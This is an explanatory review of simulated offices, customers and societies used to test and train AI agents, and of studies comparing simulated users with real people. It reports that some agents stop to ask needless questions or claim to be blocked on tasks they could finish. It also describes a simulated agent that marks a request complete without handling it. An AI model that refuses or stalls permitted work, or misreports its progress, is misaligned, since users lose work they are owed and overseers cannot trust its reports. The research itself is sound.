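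In a real office, the person who wrote the messages could have settled the matter in a minute, and asking before sending invoices isn't obviously a mistake. When GPT-6 Luna attempted a task it had found, it ended by asking a question or reporting that it was blocked 55 per cent of the time. The figure was 41 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the questions were unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask for more material on all three tasks about a risk ledger, which Claude Opus 5.5 completed perfectly every time. All changes in the simulated workspace were also authorised in advance. Even so, if nobody in the simulated company can reply, an agent loses marks for asking and can't benefit from an answer. Training on such scores would favour models that act without checking.

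### A firm that carries on

MiniCorp sells goods such as phone chargers online. Its staff include a chief executive and leads for demand, supply and finance, and each agent keeps its role for the whole run. Each week, the agents read the firm's sales and stock data, write to one another and propose decisions. The chief executive accepts or rejects each proposal, and accepted ones take effect the following week. No central program decides who speaks. A week ends when every agent is idle and no message is waiting, or when a time limit expires.

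The roles all see the same business data but are allowed to take different actions. For example, the quality engineer can identify a faulty batch, but only the supply lead can put it on hold. This is why the two exchanged about 1,300 messages without going through the chief executive.

Of 30,248 pieces of work that the agents handled, 58 per cent were left over from the week before, 31 per cent came from a colleague's message or interruption, and only 11 per cent came from the agent's own plan. Zeng and colleagues regard this as realistic, but they compare it with a general account of office life rather than a count from a real firm.

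Agents with persistent colleagues began to do things that a scripted customer can't. In one run, the supply lead noticed that 19 products were still on sale although none was in stock, and asked the demand lead to pause them. The demand lead sent back detailed replies full of data, never addressed the request, and marked the job as complete. In another case, the demand lead needed a colleague to point out a problem. Six products were off sale because the system showed them as out of stock, although they were in the warehouse. The demand lead could have seen this in its own data and had the authority to fix it, but was busy with something else until the supply lead wrote.

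Zeng and colleagues tested the firm in ten difficult situations, such as a supplier that keeps shipping defective goods, with two eight-week runs of each. In 11 of the 20 runs, the firm proposed and approved the action the situation required. When the researchers read the records, they found that a message from another role was critical in four situations and only confirmed what the responsible role already knew in two more.

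Even here, with a permanent staff, agents do most work alone. In each of six categories of work, from customer service to advertising, the agent responsible sent no messages for at least 80 per cent of items. A safety evaluator studying how agents behave under conflicting requests would have to find those cases among thousands of routine ones.

The simulator represents the firm's customers as search traffic rather than as individuals like its staff. It starts from 1,000 search phrases, distributes traffic among them, ranks the products, and calculates how likely a shopper is to click and then to buy. Rival sellers adjust their prices and advertising by rules. This can reproduce a market quite well. When the researchers cut a price by 10 per cent, the percentage rise in sales was 2.9 times the percentage fall in price, with each change measured against the midpoint of the old and new values,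 which is close to what studies of real markets have found. But the shoppers have no names, budgets or reasons to complain, so a simulation can be realistic about how demand responds to the firm's decisions while containing no customer whom an agent could mislead.

### Simulated societies

The largest simulations serve a different purpose. Smallville, a simulated town that a team at Stanford built in 2023, has 25 characters with memories and plans. Zeng and colleagues describe how news spread among them and how they coordinated without a script. AgentSociety, a later project, runs more than ten thousand characters. Emergence World runs a smaller society for weeks, and events in it have lasting consequences.

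Researchers built these simulations to study how groups behave. They have no user making a request and usually no single agent being evaluated, so their headcounts aren't comparable to those of office tests. They do show that it has been possible since at least 2023 to include 25 live characters with memories.

Descriptions of people are even easier to produce. Zeng and colleagues mention MatrAIx, a 2026 project with 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive, each with up to 1,290 attributes. A test designer could draw a new customer from such a collection for every conversation, but each agent would still be talking to one person at a time.

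### Commercial companies for training

A small industry now sells simulated workplaces for training AI agents. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, a San Francisco startup, raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for AI agents from backers including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division.

The most detailed public description is of Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer created by the technology company Turing. Its employees have salaries, duties and personal lives, suffer from burnout and rarely take time off, according to a summary by WOWO, a local news outlet, of a report in The Atlantic. Such simulated workplaces have accounts, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and gossip. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants help to write the professional scenarios, and one fictional lawsuit, about a death at an assisted-living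 facility, includes more than 100 documents.

These details suggest many people on record and a good deal of effort to connect them, but they don't establish how many of those people can interact with an agent. An office dispute might be an old email thread that the agent can read, or it might involve two characters who each write to the agent and demand its support. WOWO gives no headcount, doesn't describe any employee replying to an agent, and doesn't name the developers who train on Cirrus Sleep. An outsider can't tell from this whether a model trained with a few colleagues who reply or with thousands who appear only in records.

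Developers can also buy the records of real companies. Zeng and colleagues report that Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal data with a bid of $10 million. The data include employees' emails, Microsoft Teams messages, calendars and spreadsheets, and Google planned to use them for product development and AI training. An airline's archive would contain realistic numbers of colleagues with real relationships between them. However, it would show only what a manager wrote after a particular mistake, not what she would have written if an agent had made a different one, so on its own it can't support training by trial and error.

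### The people around a deployed agent

A fair comparison between a simulated office agent and a deployed one must use the same unit and period for both. One suitable measure is the number of distinct people per working day who write to the agent, receive something from it, or have a record changed by it. Few published figures use this measure.

The number of people is easier to estimate for simulated environments than for deployed agents. AutoBuddy-Bench has 120 tasks over 94 employee-days. If each task has one requester, at most 1.3 people a day, on average, are waiting for something from the employee the agent assists. The mailbox also contains messages from other people, and a task may have several recipients, but nobody writes again if the agent gets a task wrong.

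The clearest count for agents among real people comes from *Agents of Chaos*, which describes a two-week trial where twenty researchers could write whenever they liked. Twenty is the size of the whole group, so any one agent may have dealt with fewer participants. Researchers looking for weaknesses also behave differently from colleagues who want an invoice sent.

Other estimates have to be inferred, usually from what an agent can access. An agent in a chat channel with 200 members could in principle hear from or embarrass all of them, and an agent with a public email address could hear from anybody. These are potential contacts, so they are not comparable to the single live customer in *τ-bench*, who actually talks to the agent. The comparable figure for the *τ-bench* shop is 500, because the agent could alter any customer's record by mistake.

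Message counts don't measure how many people an agent meets either. The staff of MiniCorp, a small set of roles, exchanged 15,970 messages, or about 100 a week if they all came from the 20 eight-week runs. A real employee who receives 100 messages in a week might have heard from five people or from sixty. Usage studies that count conversations have the same weakness. They also miss third parties, since a person whose booking an agent cancels may never appear in the conversation.

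| For one office agent | AutoBuddy-Bench, one day | MiniCorp, one week | Trial with researchers, two weeks | Ordinary office deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People waiting for its work | At most 1.3 on average | Not counted | Not counted | Not established |
| People who can answer it | None described | The other roles | Up to 20 | Not established |
| People who contact it unprompted | None during the run | The other roles | Up to 20 | Not established |
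| Third parties it affects | Not counted | No individual customers | Not counted | Not established |
| Kind of evidence | Calculated from the design | Taken from the design | Number of participants | Inference from access |

Because the column is empty, we cannot estimate how much sparser the simulations are. An agent with an employee's mailbox probably deals with more than one person who can reply, because employees do. The calculations about conflicting interests and shared channels depend heavily on whether the usual number is three or thirty, and that number probably varies more between jobs than between simulators. For example, an agent that fixes code alone at night may have fewer live contacts than Mei Davis's shop assistant.

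Employers and developers could fill the column from their own logs by counting the distinct senders, recipients and owners of changed records for each agent each week. They could publish the totals without revealing what anybody wrote. Even before a company deploys agents, its archive could provide a first approximation by showing how many people each employee corresponded with and how often two of those people wanted different things.

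## Simulated users compared with real ones

The simplest check on a user simulator is to give a real person the same role and see whether the agent does equally well. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. In each, the agent talks to one person at a time, so the results can't show how an agent handles many people at once. Most studies measure whether the agent completed its task or how the conversation went, and none measures how often the agent did something harmful or unauthorised.

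### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in *τ-bench* with 451 people living in the United States. They used all 165 tasks, including the 115 shop tasks and another 50 for an airline. Each participant read a customer's instructions, played that customer in a chat with the agent, GPT-5.2, and then rated its work. Three people from separate groups attempted each task, which gave 495 conversations. The team then ran the same tasks and agent with each of 31 language models as the customer.

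The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and its highest rate was 77.8 per cent. That gap of 14 points is the largest among the 31 simulators. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. One of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

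One shop task shows where the extra success comes from. A customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode, plus the order number if the customer had it. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account, so he tried a user ID, and when it asked which order he meant, he wrote "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, order and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns.

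The same differences appear across all the tasks:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also accused the agent of incompetence more often than simulators did. Zhou and colleagues call the simulated version an "easy mode" because the agent rarely faces missing information or an annoyed customer. The label doesn't fit every row of the table, since a customer who hedges twice as often might be harder to serve. In a task about exchanging luggage, GPT-4o wrote that it must be cursed with bad luck, while the human participant asked whether the exchange was possible.

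### An index of resemblance

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulator resembles the participants. It is the average of six scores. Four concern behaviour: communication style, the amount of information in each message, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these four is itself an average over several habits, and the score for one habit is

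100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. The result is 100 if the figures are equal and approaches 0 as they diverge. With the figures in the table, GPT-4o's politeness scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100, and its use of short messages scores about 7.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. This average, the expected calibration error (ECE), enters the index as (1 − ECE) × 100. The sixth score measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent agree with the participants' ratings of the same conversations.

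DeepSeek-V3.1 came first among the 31 simulators. Its ECE was 0.119, which gives a fifth score of 88.1, and the whole index is

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

The score has terms for communication style, information, clarification, reaction to errors, success rates and ratings. Groups of people don't match one another perfectly either, and they score 92.7 when compared in the same way.

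A simulator's rank on this index is a poor guide to how accurate its success rates are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rates were about as close to the human ones as one human group's were to another's, with an ECE of 0.081 in both cases. Its index was only 60.3, largely because it scored 26.4 for communication style. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but its ECE was 0.172, more than twice as large. A developer should use the ECE to judge whether a pass rate is accurate, and the behavioural scores to judge whether a simulator can test how well an agent understands terse customers. But the behavioural scores mostly compare averages, so a simulator that always plays the same fairly polite customer could match a population that is half courteous and half rude.

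More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Resemblance to real customers tended to rise with general ability only in OpenAI's GPT series. The 31 models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026, but these results give little reason to expect that a better model alone will fix the problem.

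Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators. The simulators ranked in much the same order, although the human conversations used for comparison were still with GPT-5.2. The study has other limits that are harder to fix. The participants were mostly native English speakers in one country, three conversations per task give only a rough estimate of each task's success rate, and some tasks in this version of *τ-bench* have known errors. The measure of reactions to errors counts angry words anywhere in a conversation, not only after the agent makes a mistake.

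### How the customer judges the outcome

The participants' ratings also raise doubts about the automatic score of 0 or 1 in *τ-bench*. The participants judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33 per cent of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Some of this disagreement arises because the score has only two values. If the rules forbid a refund and the agent correctly refuses, the score is usually 1, but the customer leaves without the money. A customer may also be content with a resolution that the task's author didn't anticipate. But a satisfied customer might not notice that the agent had changed the wrong record, so the participants' opinions aren't fully reliable either.

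Simulated customers' ratings of an agent can't replace real customers' ratings. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than the participants did. It also reported more willingness to use the agent again, but judged task success slightly more strictly. Training an agent on such ratings would barely penalize it for a robotic manner that annoys real customers.

### Hard tasks and moderate ones

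Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulation sometimes makes an agent look worse. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then picked three tasks from each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent failed every time to tasks it completed every time.

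The simulation underestimated the agent's success rate with American participants on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. At the hardest level, the agent's success rate was 0 per cent in simulation and 30.8 per cent with the participants. At the moderate level, the rates were 60 per cent and 39.0 per cent.

Much of the difference between this result and the general inflation in the larger study comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. A success rate can't fall below 0, so any discrepancy at the hardest level has to be an underestimate. Chance adds to the effect, because an agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task in simulated conversations will still fail five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which puts the task in the 0 per cent group. For the same reasons, any discrepancy at the 100 per cent level has to be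 an overestimate. The result at the 60 per cent level is better evidence of a fault in the simulator, because the agent's success rate with real people could have been higher or lower, but it covers only three tasks.

Across all six levels, the agent succeeded in 50.0 per cent of simulated conversations and 45.2 per cent of those with Americans. Overall, both studies therefore found higher success with simulated users than with real ones. The gap of about 5 points may be smaller partly because Seshadri and colleagues sampled every level equally. The full set of shop tasks is easier, with a simulated success rate of 67.8 per cent, so it contains more of the tasks on which simulations overstate the agent's success. The two studies also used different agents, and the 77.8 per cent in the larger study came from the simulator that produced the highest success rate.

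The choice of simulator affects results about as much as the choice between simulators and people. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 shop tasks with the same agent and four models playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 points. They can't tell how much of the difference comes from the newer model playing the customer better, because it may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

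They also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers to find out who caused each failure. The agent was solely responsible for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 per cent of those with human customers. The customer was responsible for 40.0 per cent and 62.2 per cent. A developer who studied only the simulated conversations would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on misunderstandings.

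However, some of the human mistakes may come from the experiment. If a participant overlooks half of an instruction sheet, the agent fails because the final database doesn't match the expected one. If a real customer forgets to mention an exchange or changes her mind about it, the shop has done nothing wrong. Success rates may therefore be lower with role-playing participants than with real customers who have the same requests. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model reject conversations in which the participant had played the part badly. When checked against 51 conversations labelled by one of the researchers, the filter also rejected 6 of the 40 good ones, so it may have removed some ordinary human lapses too.

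### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

An average over all participants can hide large differences between them. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of conversations with the first group and 39.4 per cent with the second. Its success rate with simulated users was 50.0 per cent, which was close to the real rate for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second.

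The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, although the lower-scoring group had only 22 participants. Because the study recruited by race and dialect together, it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

Even for speakers of Standard American English, whose ECE was 11.7 points, the averages agreed partly because large errors at individual levels of difficulty cancelled out. The ECE for speakers of African American Vernacular English was 20.3. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulator fitted Standard American speakers best, with an ECE of 13.0, followed by Kenyans at 15.6 and Nigerians at 17.6. It fitted Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English worst, both at 18.9. The agent's success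 rates in Kenya, Nigeria and India ranged from 43.5 to 46.2 per cent, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Telling the simulator where its character lives did not reliably fix this. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it typical names and a home city in each of the three countries, the ECE fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. All of these conversations were in English, and people who mix languages in a chat may differ from a simulator in ways that neither study could detect.

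### Deciding like a customer

Participants in both studies were assigned problems that weren't their own. A participant told to return an air purifier never decides to keep it, and the simulated customer in *τ-bench* can't either, because its prompt tells it to continue until it has met its goal. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, therefore distinguishes how closely a simulator talks like a person (communicative fidelity) from how closely its decisions match those of real people with something at stake (decision fidelity).

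Chen had records of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a payment. The test works as follows:

1. Stop a real conversation 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the way through the customer's messages.
2. Give the simulator everything said so far, along with a profile of the customer, and ask it for the next message.
3. Have another language model place both the real message and the simulated one on a scale from 0 (resisting) through exploring, engaging and considering to 4 (deciding to buy).
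4. Subtract the real position from the simulated one and average the results for each conversation.

Both messages follow the same history, so the difference can't come from the agent treating the simulated customer better. In 374 conversations, the simulated messages were on average 0.09 points too keen for people who went on to buy and 0.40 points too keen for people who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25.1 per cent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. The customer was weighing up the offer in 21.9 per cent of real messages and 40.1 per cent of simulated ones. Mostly, the simulated customers asked about the price where the real ones had said they were busy, and they hardly ever decided to buy when the real ones hadn't.

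Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. Its average bias fell to about a fifth of the earlier level, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations. The simulator had become more reluctant in general, even when it played buyers. Chen concludes that the prompt is not the root cause and suggests that training models to be helpful leaves them few examples of people losing interest.

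Even a perfect simulator would show some difference between the two groups, which complicates this conclusion. Suppose ten customers have similar profiles and have had the same conversation so far. Five are about to ask the price and will later buy, and the other five are about to say "not now" and leave. Nothing in the text distinguishes them, so the best a simulator can do is ask the price half the time. It will seem too reluctant compared with the buyers and too keen compared with the others. The gap that remained after Chen changed the prompt may partly reflect what the customers had not revealed.

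The original simulator's bias is harder to explain away, because its customers were keener than the real ones in both groups, whereas a perfect simulator's would have seemed slightly more reluctant than the buyers. The error was also large at the moments that matter most to a seller. After a sales pitch, real customers weighed up the offer 45 per cent of the time and simulated ones 75 per cent. An agent trained against such customers could learn that pressure works. Since Chen tested one message at a time, the study doesn't show how many extra sales an agent would make over a whole simulated conversation.

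### Better prompts, profiles and training

The easiest way to try to make simulated users more realistic is to give them a more detailed prompt. Zhou and colleagues based one on their own findings, asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Polite messages dropped from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human figure of 11 per cent for those tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human figure of 6 per cent, and emotional language fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent despite the request for frustration. The ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. They regard this as a small first test and don't claim that prompting can't work.

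One reason for such results may be that simulated users' behaviour doesn't change in proportion to changes in their prompts. *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* (2026) describes simulators with numerical settings for personality. Many of the settings had large effects, but only 19 per cent of the pairings between a setting and a measured behaviour showed a strong linear relationship. For example, raising impatience by one step might change nothing, while raising it by another might make the simulated customer shout.

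In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the simulator samples of how real people write. They started from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and had GPT-4o turn each person's messages into a profile, producing 7,275 in all. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as repeating words for emphasis, with examples of each from that person's messages. The examples show how far to take a habit, since an instruction alone tends to produce a caricature.

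To test the profiles, the researchers had simulators recreate 600 real conversations and asked GPT-4o whether each recreation matched the original in five respects. They removed examples that came from the conversation under test. Profiles raised the match rate from 24.2 to 45.3 per cent. Technical knowledge matched about 93 per cent of the time with or without a profile, so the overall figures understate both the original problem and the improvement. The average for the other four respects (manner, style, pacing and how the person shared information) rose from 6.9 to 33.3 per cent, so GPT-4o still judged about two thirds of these comparisons to be mismatches.

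The profiles had an uneven effect on agents. In *τ-bench*, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and six simulators, adding a profile lowered the average success rate by 3.2 points on the airline tasks and 3.5 on the shop tasks. Success fell in nine of the twelve combinations and rose in the other three. With one simulator, gpt-oss-20b, it rose by 7.3 points on the airline tasks and fell by 15.5 on the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the average fall to a more realistic test. That is plausible, given the inflation in the two human studies, but a profile could make a simulated customer harder without making it more realistic, and they had no human success rates for this agent.

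The experiment also revealed a problem with hand-written personalities. Some of the original tasks tell the simulated customer to be, for example, angry or detail-oriented. When the researchers deleted these instructions, average success on the shop tasks rose from 61.4 to 68.4 per cent, and with GPT-4o as the customer it rose from 60.5 to 77.2 per cent. Models tend to overact such instructions, sometimes adding stage directions such as "sniffling", and each model overacts differently. Some of the difficulty agents seem to have with angry customers may come from this overacting.

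In *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), Google researchers tried training a simulator directly on human conversations. The paper describes more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling the participants, the researchers sent some to a helpful assistant and others to one designed to misread requests and return poor search results. Afterwards, participants reviewed their conversations and rated their satisfaction and frustration at each turn. They were paid contractors told to shop as if they meant to buy, so this study, too, lacked customers spending their own money.

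Developers want to test new agents on simulated customers, but a new agent may behave unlike any in the simulator's training data. To see how simulators handle this, Google's team trained them only on conversations with the good assistant and then had them talk to the bad one. Most datasets don't allow this test because they lack a deliberately bad assistant. One simulator was trained further on the transcripts, and another was shown similar human conversations as examples at each turn. Both became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had. A third simulator, which had only a prompt, stayed polite and patient.

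Even so, a program trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones recognised nearly all of the simulated ones. It recognised the best simulators by their flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking. Meshi and Goldman say that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be to train a good agent. A simulator's perfect grammar might not affect what the agent learns, but being slightly too patient might affect it a great deal.

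### Choosing between agents

A simulator can misestimate how often agents succeed and still rank them correctly. Suppose three agents succeed with 40, 50 and 60 per cent of real customers, and with 60, 70 and 80 per cent of simulated ones. Every simulated score is 20 points too high, but the order and the gaps are correct. Neither of the human studies with *τ-bench* can check whether the simulated ranking is correct, because each tested only one agent with real people.

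In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared five AI interviewers, which are systems that question people for market research or social science. Each interviewer ran three studies, on obesity, Asian American politics and the use of AI at work, with 30 people per study, for a total of 15 studies and 450 participants. The researchers then ran the same 15 studies with simulated participants.

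Their simulated people are more elaborate than a simulated customer with a prompt. The designers reviewed research on interviews and chose six traits that make interviewees differ, including how much they know, how well they remember and how willing they are to disclose things. Each simulated person has a level for every trait and 200 written memories, only six of which concern the topic of the study. When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five memories that best fit the question, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model uses them to answer. Experts who read excerpts rated the simulated participants as realistic as the human ones.

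The results of the 15 simulated studies closely tracked those of the human studies. Across 12 measures, such as how much of the planned interview the answers covered and how many leading questions the interviewer asked, the average correlation was 0.86. The rankings of the interviewers agreed about as well. The researchers also tried much smaller models as the simulator, and the correlation was still 0.83 with one of 4 billion parameters. This is the best evidence so far that simulated people can predict results with real ones.

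The researchers completed the design before they saw how it compared with the human results, but they then adjusted the simulated users' mix of traits to match what the human participants had reported about themselves. A team that hasn't yet interviewed anyone would have to guess that mix. The researchers also left out hostile participants as too complex to simulate, and an AI system's worst failures may well involve such people. The correlations with the human results were weakest for participants' comfort, at 0.60, and their overall experience, at 0.67.

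*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) also reports favourable results, using 909 conversations in which people worked with an AI assistant on mathematics or on writing a document. Simulators with a profile of the user's background and writing style rated the assistants much as people did. The simulated people in this study and Ivey's had much more detailed characters than the usual simulated customer. Both studies were about exchanging information, and neither involved a customer who had to decide whether to spend money.

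Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller selection of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, suggests a stricter version in Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*. Before relying on a simulator, a company would compare it with its own customer records, including dropped calls and abandoned chats, to check whether simulated customers give up as often as real ones, react to the agent in the same way, and favour the same version of the agent. A simulator that passed only the last of these checks could still help the company choose between versions, but not estimate how many customers would be satisfied.

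### Objections that go unspoken

An overly cooperative simulated customer can also hide an agent's mistake. In one airline task, the customer has a trip from New York to Chicago and the agent brings up the wrong reservation. The human participant refused to go on and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for the confusion. When the agent said another reservation was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, GPT-4o asked it to add three bags to that reservation anyway. If the agent adds them, it has the customer's permission, so a check for unauthorised changes would not flag the change. A real traveller might discover the charge later and dispute it.

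Simulated people can also be too ready to object. Ivey and colleagues read the interviews in which participants had felt least comfortable, many of them about sensitive subjects such as discrimination. Simulated participants tended to tell the interviewer that they didn't want to discuss something, and it moved on. Human participants more often kept quiet and later reported the question or left a note in the survey. Because the interviewer had received no sign of their discomfort, it was more likely to keep asking.

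## Simulated groups compared with real groups

Tests with one simulated user at a time can't show whether several simulated people behave like a real group. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It simulates five people who share an office and compares the results with recordings of the same five people.

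### An office on camera

Eleven cameras recorded a four-room office for one working week, producing 43 hours of video. The researchers labelled each person's activity as using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone or being out of the room. The video shows 55 people, but 50 of them were typically there for only about an hour on one day. The researchers simulated the other five, who came in on about four days each and stayed for about seven hours.

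Each simulated worker was a language model with a memory, a plan for the day and a text description of the rooms. It repeatedly chose an activity and carried it out. It could start, join or leave a conversation, and nearby colleagues' activities could interrupt the worker. A run covered eight hours with all five workers present.

The six methods differed in what guided each simulated worker's choices. The simplest gave the model only a name and pronouns, and another added a description written by the real worker. The other four also used the recordings. One used a summary of the worker's habits, one used two complete days for the model to imitate, one used statistics, and one used both the statistics and the summary. The statistics covered which activity usually followed which, what the worker tended to do at each time of day, and how long each activity lasted. The researchers ran each method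 three times with each of three language models.

To compare real and simulated behaviour, Cheng and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(a) is the real share of time spent on activity a, Q(a) is the simulated share and M(a) is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ P(a) log(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log(Q(a)/M(a))

It is 0 when the shares are identical. Suppose a real worker spends 60 per cent of the day at a computer, 20 per cent talking and 20 per cent out of the room, while the simulated one spends 80, 10 and 10 per cent. The divergence is then about 0.02 with natural logarithms, or 0.03 with logarithms to base 2. Most of the simulated workers were much further off than that:

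| What guided the simulated worker | Divergence in use of time | Divergence in which activity comes next | Changes of activity per day | Variation between one worker's days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.058 |
| Description by the real worker | 0.24 | 0.35 | 16 | 0.043 |
| Description with habits taken from the recordings | 0.19 | 0.31 | 12 | 0.064 |
| Description and two real days | 0.22 | 0.33 | 13 | 0.044 |
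| Description and statistics | 0.010 | 0.107 | 65 | 0.018 |
| Habits and statistics together | 0.010 | 0.091 | 59 | 0.026 |
| *Real workers* | | | *27* | *0.097* |

People's written descriptions of themselves were hardly more useful than their names. Across all the measures, Cheng and colleagues found five clear differences between the two methods, three favouring the description and two favouring the name alone. Workers simulated using statistics divided their time almost exactly as real workers did, but they changed activity more than twice as often, and each had nearly the same day every time. An assistant that waits for a quiet moment to ask its user a question would find too few such moments in an office simulated using statistics, and too many in one simulated from descriptions alone.

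The researchers scored the methods that used statistics against the same recordings the statistics came from, so the figure of 0.010 shows only how well a simulator can reproduce a week when it is given statistics from that week. The study covered only five workers, so the results may not hold for other offices.

Averaging over the workers made every method look better. If one person talks to colleagues all morning and another talks all afternoon, a simulation in which both talk on and off all day matches the office average but neither person's actual pattern. The errors for individuals matter more for an agent that has to learn when a particular colleague is free.

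The study compares how much each person talked, but not who talked to whom or whether one person's request changed another's plans. It therefore tests five individual workers in a shared setting more than it tests them as a group. The simulation also omits the 50 other people. If each visited once during a five-day week, about ten came each day, twice the number of regular workers. The study can't show how leaving them out affected the five simulated workers.

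### What would validate a simulated society

Researchers often judge a simulated society by whether its conversations and events seem human. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that this is weak evidence, because many ways of making a decision can produce the same plausible text. For example, a simulated employee might report a colleague's mistake and explain that she cares about the firm. She would write the same thing if the model had a habit of reporting whatever it noticed. Her behavior could distinguish the two explanations only if circumstances changed, for example if a manager started punishing people for bringing bad news.

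Li and Tao also object to treating a society as a set of conversations. What people do depends on what they can see, what the rules allow and what they stand to gain, and the same people may behave differently under another voting system or another way of ranking posts. When a simulation leaves these things to the prompt, researchers can attribute to the characters an effect that comes from the simulation's design. For instance, if three simulated colleagues always reply in the same order, the third always reads the other two replies first, so their agreement may result from the order of speaking.

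One proposed formal simulator keeps the rules for what people observe and who may act separate from the language model. In each round, a visibility rule determines what each person observes, and a scheduler picks who may act. Those people act, their memories change, and the shared world moves to its next state. The number of people is a single parameter, N, while the density of interaction depends largely on the visibility rule and the scheduler. Even with twenty-five characters, a setting is sparse if they act one at a time and see only their own messages.

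Instead of plausibility, Li and Tao would accept evidence from three kinds of test:

- **Behaviour under constraints.** Characters should respond sensibly to costs and incentives. If a simulated firm starts to audit expenses, staff should pad fewer claims.
- **Sensitivity to mechanisms.** Changing one part of the design should move the results in a stable and sensible direction. If a public channel becomes private, fewer people should learn what an agent posts there.
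- **Stability of comparisons.** If agent A does better than agent B, it should still do better after a change of random seed or a rewording of the prompts.

None of these tests requires a recording of a real society, which makes them practical but limited. A simulated office could pass all three and still have far more whistle-blowers than a real one. Li and Tao don't think matching real averages is enough either, because a simulation can match them for the wrong reasons.

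Other researchers believe realistic individuals would be enough to produce realistic groups. Li and Tao reply that even a perfect character has to react to the information and incentives it receives, so an unrealistic setting will produce unrealistic results. Another objection is that writing out all the rules would bring back the rigidity of older simulations, with language models merely narrating what the rules had already determined. Li and Tao partly concede this, but argue that leaving the rules out only hides the designer's assumptions in prompts and software, where they are harder to check.

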